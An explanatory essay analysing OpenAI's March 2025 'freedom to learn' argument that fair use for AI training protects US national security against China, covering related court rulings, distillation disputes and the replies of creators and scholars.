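# OpenAI's "freedom to learn" argument: fair use for AI training as national security against China

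## What did OpenAI and Google ask the White House to do about copyright?

In its "freedom to learn" argument, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told the White House in March 2025 that American companies should be allowed to train artificial intelligence on copyrighted works without the owners' permission. The company argued that Chinese developers will use such works whatever American law requires, so the United States will lose its lead in AI to China, and some of its security, if it stops its own developers from using them. Copyright disputes usually concern what the copier took and what the owner lost, but OpenAI's argument adds the national interest. Google defended the same copying on narrower grounds in its own submission to the White House that day.

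### Training, copying and fair use

A language model is a very large set of numbers that start out with no useful content. Developers collect text from websites, books and newspapers, have the model predict each next fragment of it, and use software to correct the numbers a little after every error. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), a reply to the British government, describes models as software that makes predictions from patterns and stores no works, though models can reproduce some passages that recur often in their data. The legal difficulty arises in training, because developers need complete copies of the works and copyright reserves copying to the owner. They also copy more than once. According to OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI*, the company trains each new generation of models from scratch on a new dataset.

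American law excuses some copying as fair use. Under section 107 of the Copyright Act, courts weigh four factors:

- **Purpose and character of the use.** Copying weighs towards fair use if it is transformative, meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original work, and commercial copying weighs the other way.
- **Nature of the work.** Copying a factual work is easier to justify than copying a novel or a song.
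- **Amount copied.** Taking a whole work counts against the copier, although courts have accepted complete copies where the purpose required them, as when Google scanned books to make them searchable.
- **Effect on the market.** Copying that displaces sales or licences of the original weighs against fair use.

Judges apply these factors case by case, so a developer may not learn whether it needed permission until years after training the model.

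In March 2025, OpenAI was still waiting for courts to decide whether training on copyrighted work was fair use. The New York Times had sued it and Microsoft in December 2023, and novelists and other newspapers had also sued. Fortune's *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) reported that most of the cases against AI companies were unresolved. In February, a federal judge had rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had copied Thomson Reuters's legal summaries to build a rival research tool. Ross's product did not generate text as ChatGPT does, but the ruling showed that the defence could fail.

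On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. R1 came close to the best American systems, and anyone could download it free. Three days later President Trump ordered officials to draw up an AI Action Plan. On 6 February the National Science Foundation called for comments on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), in its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025). The request limited replies to 15 pages, set a deadline of 15 March, and listed intellectual property among about twenty suggested topics. NITRD, the federal office that collected the replies, lists 10,068 of them in *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*.

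### OpenAI's submission

OpenAI replied with a letter of 13 March 2025 from Chris Lehane (2025), its vice president of global affairs. The letter fills the permitted 15 pages and makes five sets of proposals. Copyright comes third, after an argument against state AI laws and a plan for export controls, and takes up little more than a page.

Lehane began with the legal argument. He wrote that OpenAI trains its models "to not replicate works for consumption by the public", and that the models instead extract "patterns, linguistic structures, and contextual insights". He concluded that training serves the aims of copyright because it makes something new "without eroding the commercial value of those existing works". This argument addresses the first and fourth fair use factors. Lehane did not address the other two, which are awkward for a company that copies whole novels. He also gave no evidence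 for the claim about commercial value, which the plaintiffs contest. And a model trained not to replicate works may still replicate them. The New York Times had attached to its complaint long passages that an OpenAI model had reproduced almost word for word from its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the model to get them.

In its letter to the White House, OpenAI did not address how a company obtains its copies. Nor did it include any of the three conditions for a right to train that it had suggested in its British reply, filed on 25 February: developers should use lawfully obtained copies, should not distribute those copies or use them for anything other than training, and should take reasonable measures against infringing outputs.

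European Union law has a text and data mining exception that permits copying works for computational analysis unless rights holders opt out. Lehane objected that opt-outs make the supply of data unpredictable and hurt small companies most. He predicted the same barriers in Britain, where the government was then leaning towards a similar scheme. In its fuller reply to the British government, OpenAI argued that developers in the EU struggle to tell which works are off limits because of a lack of technical standards, and that most copyrighted data may become unavailable if opting out becomes easy. Lehane also credited fair use with much of America's success in AI start-ups, investment and research, and blamed "rigid copyright rules" for repressing innovation elsewhere. The letter contains no figures to support either claim.

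Earlier in the letter, Lehane listed "copyright arbitrage" among China's strategic advantages, meaning its ability to benefit from differences in copyright rules. In his account, China gains because the United States has no statute that clearly protects AI training, and because European opt-outs leave developers with less data. He argued that China is unlikely to respect any of these regimes and probably has the same data already, so restrictions put American laboratories at a disadvantage while "gaining little in the way of protections for the original IP creators". That last point is addressed to authors as much as to officials, since it implies that a US ban would not protect their work if it will be copied anyway.

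Lehane first wrote that China was "unlikely" to respect foreign copyright and "likely" to have the data. Six pages later, in the copyright section, he wrote more confidently that there is "little doubt" Chinese developers will enjoy "unfettered access" to data. His reason was the Chinese state's support for critical industries, which is not evidence of what DeepSeek or anyone else trained on. In the line the press quoted most, he wrote that if Chinese developers have that access and American ones lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

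The section's title, "Promoting the Freedom to Learn", has two meanings. In the letter's summary, which OpenAI (2025) repeated in its public announcement, the company asks the government to secure "Americans' freedom to learn from AI" and to preserve "American AI models' ability to learn from copyrighted material". Nobody had sued to stop people learning from AI. The lawsuits are about companies copying works and adjusting models with them, which is also the subject of almost the entire section. Calling both of these learning gives a commercial permission some of the appeal of a civil liberty, but it doesn't help a court decide whether the company may make the copies.

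### The argument in five premises

The letter never sets the argument out in order. Put together from its different pages, it runs as follows:

1. Access to copyrighted data matters greatly for the capability of AI models.
2. Chinese developers will have that access whatever the law says.
3. Without fair use, American developers will not have it.
4. The United States would therefore lose its lead in AI.
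5. That loss would harm national security, so the government should defend fair use.

Premises 2 and 3 create the gap between the two countries, and premise 1 determines how much that gap matters. Other companies stated premise 1 more strongly than OpenAI did. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in comments quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*, called access to training data "now the most important factor in determining global AI leadership". The opening pages of Lehane's letter attribute earlier progress mainly to data and to the computing power used in training. They add that OpenAI had since found another source of gains in the computing power a model uses while it answers, which would make data one input among several.

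Premise 3 is ambiguous. A company that loses fair use can no longer copy without permission, but it can still buy permission. OpenAI itself told the British government about its partnerships with news organisations. In the same comments, it opposed a general licensing rule, arguing that the largest technology companies, with their big profits and their own data, would gain at the expense of challengers such as OpenAI. That may well be right, but it is a concern about industry concentration and does not show that China would win.

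Premise 5 also moves quickly from a harm to one remedy. A government that feared a shortage of training data could instead pay for licences or release its own data, and the letter includes a request for the release of data.

### The four requests

Lehane proposed that the government take steps to keep the copyright system supportive of American AI, "including by" doing four things:

- **Shape international copyright policy.** The government should influence international discussions of copyright and AI, and work to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their rules on American firms.
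- **Assess the data available to American firms.** This includes finding out whether other countries restrict American companies' access to data and other critical inputs.
- **Open government data.** The government should encourage more access to data that it holds or supports.
- **Monitor litigation and weigh in.** The government should follow domestic policy debates and pending lawsuits, and intervene where "fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk".

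The first request responds to a campaign by rights holders. As Complete Music Update's *Trump must weigh in on AI copyright debate* explains, they had been asking governments to require that any model sold in a country comply with that country's copyright law, wherever it was trained. Under such a rule, winning on fair use in American courts would not be enough to sell a model abroad. Lehane wrote that the request for government data would matter most if changing copyright rules cut off other sources. He was therefore planning for an outcome that, a few lines earlier, he had said would end the AI race.

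Much of the press described the request differently. TechCrunch's *OpenAI calls for US government to codify 'fair use' for AI training* and Neowin's *OpenAI wants the US government to establish 'fair use' protections* both reported that OpenAI wanted fair use written into law. Meyer described the request as "a clear copyright exemption", and Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption* reported that Google had asked for one too.

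The text does not support this. None of the four requests is for a statute. OpenAI did want one to override state AI laws, and it says in a footnote to that section that doing so "will require an act of Congress". The copyright section has no such note. OpenAI ends it by hoping that AI "remains protected under longstanding copyright principles". A defendant would write this way if it believed the law was already on its side. A judge might have taken a request for Congress to legalise training as a sign that training was not yet legal.

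Still, the reporters had some basis for their reading. In the arbitrage passage, OpenAI does complain that the United States does not clearly protect training by statute, and "including by" leaves room for further steps. That complaint is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had told the British government two weeks earlier, that it could invest in the United States because American law "has exceptions including fair use that protect AI development". It openly asked Britain to legislate a broad text and data mining exception, since Britain has no equivalent of American fair use.

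Others who answered OSTP's call were more direct. Meta asked President Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. In the submission *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, law professor Sag (2025) wanted the plan itself to affirm the importance of fair use for training. OpenAI's request to "weigh in" was vaguer, but it had more practical reach because the pending litigation included the suits against OpenAI. Complete Music Update took it as a call for the president to intervene if the courts seemed likely to reject fair use. The Justice Department intervened in the New York Times's case in September 2026.

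### What changed between January and March

Lehane presented the copyright proposals as an update to OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, *AI in America* (2025), dated 13 January, a week before the release of R1. The Blueprint has no section on copyright and does not argue from fair use. In a few sentences of the infrastructure chapter, OpenAI asks that AI be able to learn from publicly available information "just like humans do", while the law protects creators from unauthorised digital replicas. There it also complains that some developers abroad "make no effort to respect" the owners of intellectual property, and warns that the same content will train AI elsewhere "for the benefit of other economies".

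OpenAI's earlier position therefore already included premise 2 and an economic version of premise 4. By March, OpenAI had named China in place of unspecified other countries, recast the economic loss as a threat to national security, proposed fair use as the remedy, and dropped digital replicas. The comparison supports the charge in Platformer that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before anyone had heard of the company. R1 cannot have been the reason for a position that OpenAI published a week before the model came out, though this does not make the argument wrong.

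### Google's submission, and Anthropic's

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's … Request for Information* (2025) gives copyright one paragraph in 12 pages. It discusses copyright, privacy and patents as three areas of law that can impede access to training data. Google wrote that AI owed much of its progress to "balanced copyright rules", including fair use and exceptions for text and data mining. It said these rules allow training on publicly available works "without significantly impacting rightsholders". Google's example is scientific papers, which AI systems can search for insights and new hypotheses.

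Google also made a more practical argument in the same paragraph, that exceptions spare developers "often highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations with data holders". It did not explain whom the imbalance favours, and a company of its size is not obviously the weaker party. Google also assumed that developers can negotiate for data. By this account, licensing takes time and money, which is a much weaker claim than OpenAI's that losing fair use would end the race.

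Google did not tie copyright to China. Its submission names China only in the paragraph on patents, where Google worried that foreign holders of wrongly granted American patents could block American companies. The submission also refers generally to a "global AI competition" and an American lead that is "not assured", so a reader could connect copyright to China, but Google left premises 2 to 5 out of its case for fair use. Google asked for federal policies that "preserve access to data for fair learning", in the words of its blog summary, but did not ask for a statute or for help in court.

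The two companies also treated text and data mining exceptions differently. Google listed them beside fair use as a model and did not mention opt-outs, whereas OpenAI attacked the European version because of its opt-out. Their positions are closer than this suggests, because Google (2025), in its own reply to the British consultation, praised exceptions that cover commercial uses, with Japan and Singapore as examples, and said it was "no coincidence" that innovation had taken root in countries with such rules. In a June 2026 paper quoted in PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use*, Google again defended training, calling it transformative and comparing it to an art student walking through a gallery.

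Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, had replied to OSTP on 6 March without raising copyright or fair use. Its reply did address China, asking for tighter controls on chip exports and noting that R1 would answer questions about biological weapons. It mentions intellectual property only as something that belongs to AI companies and that foreign powers might steal. Authors and music publishers were also suing Anthropic, which was relying on fair use in its defense, so the omission is little evidence that it disagreed with OpenAI about the law.

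## Would copyright limits on training give China the lead in AI?

OpenAI's argument depends on three factual claims: Chinese developers will have access to copyrighted data regardless of the law (premise 2), such data matters greatly to what a model can do (premise 1), and the United States would lose its lead without that data (premise 4). Chinese court rulings largely support the claim about access, because no known case has stopped a major developer from training. The other two claims are weaker. In late 2026 Chinese companies were short of American chips and of answers from American models to train on, and nobody has shown that losing copyrighted text would set American companies back as much as those shortages set back Chinese ones.

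### What Chinese courts have decided

The best evidence for OpenAI's view of China is a ruling by a court in Hangzhou. A Shanghai company with rights in Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, sued a platform where users trained LoRAs, small add-on models that make an image generator draw a particular character. In its appeal judgment of 30 December 2024, the court favoured a lenient standard for collecting data and training, and a stricter one for outputs and their later use. According to the law firm CMS's case summary, *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, this was the first Chinese judgment to find that training generative AI complies with fair use.

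The platform still lost, because it should have known what its users were doing and took no effective steps to prevent it. But it had to pay only 30,000 yuan, about $4,200, according to Chambers' legal guide *Intellectual Property 2026*. The court also rejected an unfair competition claim, reasoning that the technology was neutral and that finding new uses for generative AI did not violate commercial ethics, as Mondaq's *Landmark Ruling on AI Generated Content and Copyright Infringement in China* explains. A developer that expects judgments like this one has little reason to stop training.

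CMS's reading goes further than the case required, though. The dispute was about a platform's responsibility for its users, and the court treated some of those users' training as infringing. China's written rules do not exempt training either. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to respect intellectual property, including in training data.

Other courts have enforced copyright against AI services and their users. On 8 February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held a different platform directly liable because its system produced Ultraman images at users' request, and awarded 10,000 yuan. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), the court did not rule on training because another company had supplied the image generator.

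In May 2026 a Shanghai court upheld a finding that a user had infringed copyright by training and publishing image models of a popular animation character, according to MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026). The infringement included copying the character while preparing the data and training the model. The platform was not held liable. The user set out to reproduce a single character, so the ruling leaves open whether training a general model on billions of web pages would also infringe.

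Chinese developers increasingly claim that training on copyrighted works is fair use, which they would have little need to argue if they could simply ignore copyright. MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate* (2026) reports that Hu Kaizhong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and deputy director of a research centre under the National Copyright Administration, argued in July 2026 that most training in China fails the legal standard. In September the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidelines for AI disputes, according to *China’s Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026). The 24 articles cover copyright and data training, among other subjects. Chinese law on training, like American law, is still developing.

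Chinese courts do enforce copyright against people who use AI to sell other people's work. In 2025 a Beijing court sentenced four defendants to up to 18 months in prison for making more than 3,000 jigsaw puzzles from illustrations they had altered, according to China Daily's *Beijing court hands AI copyright violators up to 18 months in prison* (2025). But those defendants sold near-copies, whereas the rulings on AI models ended in liability for one individual and small payments by two platforms. No American publisher was a party to any of those rulings. Lehane went too far in predicting "unfettered access", but he was probably right that Chinese copyright law will not keep the largest developers from the text they want.

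### If both countries already have the text

Lehane's claim that China "already likely has access to all the same data" explains why he thought copyright limits would hurt only the United States. But if both countries train on much the same text, fair use only keeps them equal in that input, and any American lead has to come from something else. OpenAI's argument could still hold, because the United States could lose that lead if it alone lost access to the text. Whether it would depends on whether losing the disputed works would set American models back by more than their present lead.

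The United States leads China in AI by a matter of months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models (Dagher, 2026, *America Must Protect Its Training Data*). By late November, export controls and a crackdown on distillation threatened to leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. A modest setback from copyright limits would leave the United States ahead, but losing a year of progress would erase its lead.

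### Text, algorithms and chips

Experiments support the view that data matters greatly. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

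Much of the improvement in data came from copying more of the web. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens, or word fragments, from pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 the collections drew on scrapes of the whole internet. Most web pages are under copyright even when anyone can read them, so a strict consent rule would cover far more than novels and newspapers. Premise 1 is therefore more plausible than it sounds when critics reduce the dispute to a few famous books.

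Still, Patel and Han did not train a model with the copyrighted works removed. Part of the gain they measured came from better filtering, which requires no extra permission to copy. Their largest training runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, and they warned that careful selection may matter less for large models, which can absorb almost anything. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a limit ten million times higher than Patel and Han's largest runs. The quantity of text might matter more at that scale, which would help OpenAI's case, but the experiment was too small to test this.

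In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more from the same computing power. This is compatible with Patel and Han's result, since many estimates of algorithmic progress include better ways of choosing data. Kaplan also distinguished the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, from a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for succeeding at tasks. Developers use the second stage to improve how well a model solves scientific problems and writes code. Those skills bear directly on national security, and developers can improve them in ways other than training on more books.

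Better methods depend in turn on chips. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a simple model of this relationship:

software progress ∝ (research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (computing power for research)<sup>0.45</sup>

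On these figures, a laboratory that lost half its research computing but kept its staff would make progress at 0.5<sup>0.45</sup>, or about 73%, of its former rate. The exponents are assumptions, but they allow a rough estimate of how much a chip shortage would slow progress. OpenAI has offered no similar estimate for a shortage of copyrighted text.

Delays at Chinese AI companies also give some idea of how much restrictions can slow development. On 19 November 2026, a US rule began requiring licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI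 missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The chip rule could delay the release into 2027.

Chinese companies can make up for some of this with better design. Z.AI released a smaller model that month, with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and said it performed as well as models three or four times its size. The reported delays are also forecasts from people inside the companies, who may want to blame American policy for their own problems. Even so, they link a specific restriction to a delay of a specific length, which Lehane's letter does not do for copyright.

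AI companies still need data, but not all of it comes from copying published works. Dagher argued that they can no longer collect enough by scraping the internet. They now buy specialised training material from American firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which also sell to Chinese laboratories. AI companies don't need fair use to get this material, because they buy it. To protect the American lead, officials could restrict sales to Chinese laboratories without changing copyright law.

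Premise 4 therefore lacks its most important number, an estimate of how long losing fair use would delay developers. The delay would depend on how much text they could license instead, which creators and copyright scholars have discussed. Whether it gave China the lead would depend on what Chinese developers did with the extra time, and in 2026 they were limited by a lack of chips.

### Do defence systems need television drama?

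Microsoft has also brought security into the copyright debate. In *AI’s national security facade threatens American intellectual property*, an opinion piece for the conservative site Human Events, Chamberlain (2025) reported that the company held a dinner for Washington's China hawks in July 2025 and argued for training on copyrighted works without a licence. He objected that defence systems need specialised material, such as decades of government satellite imagery and weather data, "rather than episodes of Yellowstone", a television drama. He added that commercial language models are often unsuitable for defence because they invent facts, misunderstand technical terms and are open to attack. He wanted companies to help make government data machine-readable instead.

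Supporters of the security argument reply that military uses also depend on general-purpose models, which need copyrighted text to work well. The two sides partly agree, since both describe adapting a general model that retains what it learned from ordinary text. Chamberlain wrote that defence applications require "fine-tuning", which means further training of an existing model on narrower data. In OpenAI's letter, Lehane similarly asked the government to fund custom models trained on classified datasets and fine-tuned for work such as geospatial intelligence.

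So Chamberlain has not shown that copyrighted text is irrelevant to defence, though his opponents have not shown that all of it matters. A general model that had never seen a scientific paper or an engineering manual would probably make a poor military assistant, whereas losing television scripts might make no difference. The security case for copying surely varies with the type of work, but OpenAI's argument treats all copyrighted works alike.

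Chamberlain also pointed out that creative industries themselves contribute to national security, through American cultural influence abroad and a trade surplus he put at $37 billion. If unlicensed training damages those industries, that loss should be weighed against any security benefit from the training.

### Training on American models

On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department told the court hearing The New York Times's case that OpenAI's training on copyrighted text was fair use and "exceedingly transformative". Eight days later, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns …* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI condemned Chinese companies for distilling American models, that is, training their own models on those models' outputs. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, concluded that Washington "can't have it both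 ways".

The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They said the companies used proxy services to get around geographic restrictions and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* recounts that Anthropic had earlier accused three of the six of holding 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of the agencies' details are doubtful. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 months after both, so at most the claim can apply to later versions.

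Distillation resembles ordinary training in important ways. In both, a company uses material that others paid to produce, without their consent, to build a commercial product, and can say that it extracts patterns and doesn't keep copies. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* explains that a company distilling a model studies only its answers and never sees its code or internal numbers. Copyright protects expression, not methods of operation. If training on a newspaper is transformative, it is hard to see why training on a chatbot's answers would be theft.

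The differences concern contract, access and competition. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic agree to terms that forbid using outputs to build rival models, and AI companies have relied on those terms more than on intellectual property law, according to *Distilling the arguments down*. The Chinese companies also allegedly lied about who and where they were. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) argued that the wrong was this systematic fraud, not distillation itself. A distilled chatbot also competes directly with the chatbot it learned from, whereas a chatbot trained on a novel usually serves a different purpose from the novel.

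American developers cannot always rely on these differences. Many news sites have terms that forbid scraping, and authors accuse several American companies of taking books from pirate libraries. Ross Intelligence lost its fair use defence after building a rival to the service it had copied. Chinese courts also protect AI developers from one another. A Beijing court found that a company had competed unfairly by using another's model structure and parameters, according to the OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026). This copying was more direct than distillation.

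US officials' two positions would be consistent if they objected only to fraud and broken contracts. But the security agencies went further. They recognised distillation as a legitimate technique, yet described the extraction of American models' "capabilities" as a threat to technological leadership. A newspaper could describe its own loss from AI training in much the same way.

The dispute also bears on OpenAI's premises. If distillation is the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, as the agencies said, then free access to the world's text was not enough to make those companies competitive, and they needed American models as well. A copyright ruling that slowed OpenAI might then slow its Chinese rivals too, because they would have less to learn from. The size of this effect is uncertain. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urged policymakers to find out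 how much distillation contributes before they restrict models further. The War on the Rocks analysis predicted that stopping distillation would slow China's progress but not halt it, since Moonshot had developed some abilities on its own, including the coordination of many AI agents.

### Other arguments from the race with China

The copyright argument is one of several race arguments, in which a company or an official opposes a rule on the grounds that it slows American AI developers but not Chinese ones. Lehane made two in consecutive points of the same letter. The point before copyright arbitrage was that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" when American states pass their own AI laws. He wrote that states could enforce such laws more easily against domestic companies than Chinese ones, and that the burden could weaken national security. He counted 781 proposed state bills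 on AI that year, and asked the federal government to protect companies that agreed to work with it from state rules on the security of advanced models.

In 2026, the Justice Department used the same form of argument against clean-air interests to defend the gas turbines that power data centres of xAI, the company Elon Musk founded. Protecting the interests of authors, state legislators and people who live near turbines can delay AI companies or cost them money, but so can taxes and safety rules for building sites. A race argument could apply to nearly any of these, so a government cannot decide which rules to give up from the form of the argument alone.

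Anyone who argues that a copyright rule would give China the lead has to show how long the rule would delay American developers after they had adapted to it, and that Chinese developers do not face a similar burden. The delay also has to be long enough to change who leads, and the security gained by avoiding it has to outweigh whatever the rule protects. Even then, the case for dropping the rule fails if a remedy that sacrifices less of that protection would prevent the same delay.

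The turbine argument is stronger on this point, because chips are useless without electricity and the Chinese delays of 2026 show how much computing power matters. Its supporters would still need to show that xAI could not get enough power in a cleaner way. Lehane's evidence of unequal treatment under state laws is weaker, because a Chinese company that does business in California must also follow Californian law, even if the state finds it harder to enforce.

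The rulings from Hangzhou and elsewhere are reasonable evidence that copyright restricts Chinese developers less in practice. Patel and Han's experiment is evidence that data matters. But OpenAI has not supplied any measurement of how much worse its models would be without unlicensed works. Because it trains each generation of models from scratch, it could train two smaller models, one with the disputed works and one without, and publish the difference in performance.

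## How have creators and copyright scholars answered?

Creators answered OpenAI by insisting that AI models depend on their work, which supports premise 1, and arguing that companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars should pay for it. Their reply matters most for premise 3, that American developers would lose access to copyrighted data without fair use. The largest companies could probably afford licences for most professional books and journalism, but nobody has shown how they could license the rest of the web, which supplies most of the training text.

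### What creators told the White House

In March 2025 more than 400 people in film, television and music, including Paul McCartney and Cate Blanchett, sent OSTP an open letter (Euronews, 2025), which is reprinted in No Film School's *400+ Hollywood Filmmakers Fight Back Against AI Copyright Rules*. The signatories said their industry supports over 2.3 million American jobs and underpins American "soft power abroad". They wrote that Google and OpenAI could afford to negotiate licences like any other business, and that access to films, writing and music "is not a matter of national security".

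The signatories also claimed to speak for scientists, engineers, doctors and software developers, whose work AI companies copy too. This gives them more allies but weakens their point about security, because engineering and software plainly matter to defence, even if films have little to do with it, as Chamberlain argued.

The Copyright Alliance (2025), a trade body, gave a larger figure, telling OSTP that the core copyright industries contributed more than $2 trillion to the American economy in 2023, or 7.66% of it. That total includes software, so technology companies account for part of it. It also measures the size of these industries rather than how much they would lose if training stayed free, which creators have not estimated.

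The Alliance argued that strong copyright gives the United States its advantage over China. The News/Media Alliance made a similar claim on behalf of more than 2,200 publishers in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's … Request for Information* (2025), writing that China's lax rules lead to "fragile economies" with less original creativity. This may be true of films and music, but it is harder to believe of AI, where Chinese developers have come within months of their American rivals.

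The creators' better argument is that authors shouldn't have to subsidise AI companies. In comments to OSTP that October, the Authors Guild (2025) pointed out that nobody proposes to give these companies free electricity, data centres or programmers to beat China. The Guild said full-time writers earn a median of about $20,000 a year from writing, and asked why they should subsidise Anthropic, then valued at $183 billion. Even someone who accepts all five premises has to answer this objection, because public money could pay for the licences instead. But the comparison with electricity assumes that authors have a right to charge for training, and the courts are still deciding whether they do.

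Several creators' groups said the China argument was an excuse. The Guild called it "a red herring" from companies that would rather not pay. Vitale (2025), who heads CreativeFuture, a coalition of more than 500 companies and organisations, told OSTP that some people were using the race as a "pretext" for letting AI companies ignore property rights. OpenAI's January blueprint gives this charge some support. But creators have a financial interest too, and neither side's motives show whether a licensing requirement would slow American AI.

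Authors do not all agree. The Authors Alliance (2025), which represents writers who want their work to circulate widely, told OSTP that AI training is "a quintessential fair use". The trade bodies sided with OpenAI on one point. The Copyright Alliance and the News/Media Alliance both asked the government to oppose European-style opt-outs, but their reason differed from OpenAI's. They argued that owners cannot make an opt-out work because copies of a song or an article sit on many sites they do not control.

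### Scholars on the national interest

Sag, who teaches law at Emory University, told OSTP that training is usually fair use but that American courts might decide otherwise. If they did, he wrote, Congress should pass a law to allow training again. He saw no way to do this through agency rules or executive action, the quicker routes some companies preferred. He also supported premise 2, predicting that if the Chinese Communist Party came to see copyright as an obstacle to AI, Chinese law would change "almost instantaneously".

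Unlike OpenAI, however, Sag expected an American defeat on fair use to move training abroad, not stop it. Companies could train in Singapore, Israel or Japan, where the law is more permissive, and serve American customers from there or bring the finished models home. He argued that this would be legal because a trained model generally contains patterns rather than copies.

If Sag is right, premise 3 is false for any company that can move its training abroad. The United States would lose some investment to friendly countries, but OpenAI would keep its data and its models. The move might still fail if rights holders won their campaign to apply local copyright law to imported models, or if courts ordered existing models destroyed, as some plaintiffs ask.

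Edward Lee is a law professor at Santa Clara University who tracks the American lawsuits against AI companies. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Lee (2025) noted China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and said that America's own national priority "counsels caution". He wanted judges to rule narrowly and Congress to wait until the higher courts had decided. Lee thought that training usually has a highly transformative purpose but might not be fair use if the model routinely reproduces protected works.

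In practice, Lee's caution mostly helps AI companies. He invoked it against two judges' suggestions that downloading pirated books is infringement whatever the purpose, and that market dilution would make most training illegal. He had separate legal objections to both suggestions, but he based the caution itself on Google v. Oracle (2021), in which the Supreme Court declined to decide more than necessary because technology and business were changing so quickly. That reasoning supports narrow rulings for either side and does not depend on China.

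Other writers reject the competitiveness argument altogether. Matthew Stratton, a former lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, did so before OpenAI wrote its letter. In *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, which he completed in December 2024 for a Columbia law journal, Stratton (2025) saw no "countervailing public policy reason" to excuse developers from buying licences. He thought licensing served the public interest, because books and journalism advance science and hold governments to account, and their publishers need the income.

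The commentator Stephens (2025), in *Should We Throw Copyright Under the Bus to Compete with China*, calls China a "bogeyman" that the industry has raised to escape its legal obligations. Illusion of More's *Inapt Mixing of National Defense with Copyright Law Raises Broader Questions* objects that courts decide fair use case by case, based on what a particular defendant did, whereas the need to beat China would excuse every developer at once. The argument therefore amounts to a request for a general exemption, which is a matter for Congress.

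### Can developers buy the access they would lose?

By March 2025, AI companies and rights holders had publicly announced more than 100 major licensing deals, according to the News/Media Alliance. The sellers included News Corp, the publisher Wiley, Getty Images and Universal Music. The Authors Guild cites a report that the academic publisher Taylor & Francis was set to make £58 million from AI in 2024. Kohl estimates in *On Neutral Ground* that AI companies committed $2.9 billion in licensing fees in 2025, mostly to a few large publishers.

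Stratton argued that a developer would need few contracts. The publishers' association has about 110 members, and a licence from one large publisher could cover more than 100,000 titles. By comparison, Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training, held about 190,000 books. For journalism, he cited a study of early training collections. Fifteen publishing groups accounted for about 10% of the links in one collection and 12% in another.

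Sag replied that such deals cover a tiny part of what a leading model needs. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens. In his comments to OSTP, Sag generously assumed that The New York Times prints 50 pages a day with 4,000 words on each, and that a word makes 1.3 tokens:

50 × 4,000 × 7 × 1.3 = 1.82 million tokens a week

At that rate the newspaper would need about 158,500 years to produce enough text for Llama 3. (In a later essay Sag put it at 316,000 years, which makes the same point.)

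The calculation shows that no single publisher can supply enough text to train a model, but not how much all professional publishers could supply together or how useful their text is. Stratton's percentages suggest a larger share, but they come from collections like the 2019 one that Patel and Han tested, which was less than a thousandth the size of Llama 3's training data. News probably makes up a much smaller share of a scrape of the whole web.

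Books are also more valuable than their quantity suggests. In internal emails that Lee quotes, Meta's developers called a pirated library of books "essential" to matching the best models. Yet Meta told the US Copyright Office that training data is "highly substitutable", and that a model works just as well without any specific piece of it. Both statements can be true, because a developer needs books but can do without any particular one. A single author therefore has almost no bargaining power, while publishers as a group have a good deal.

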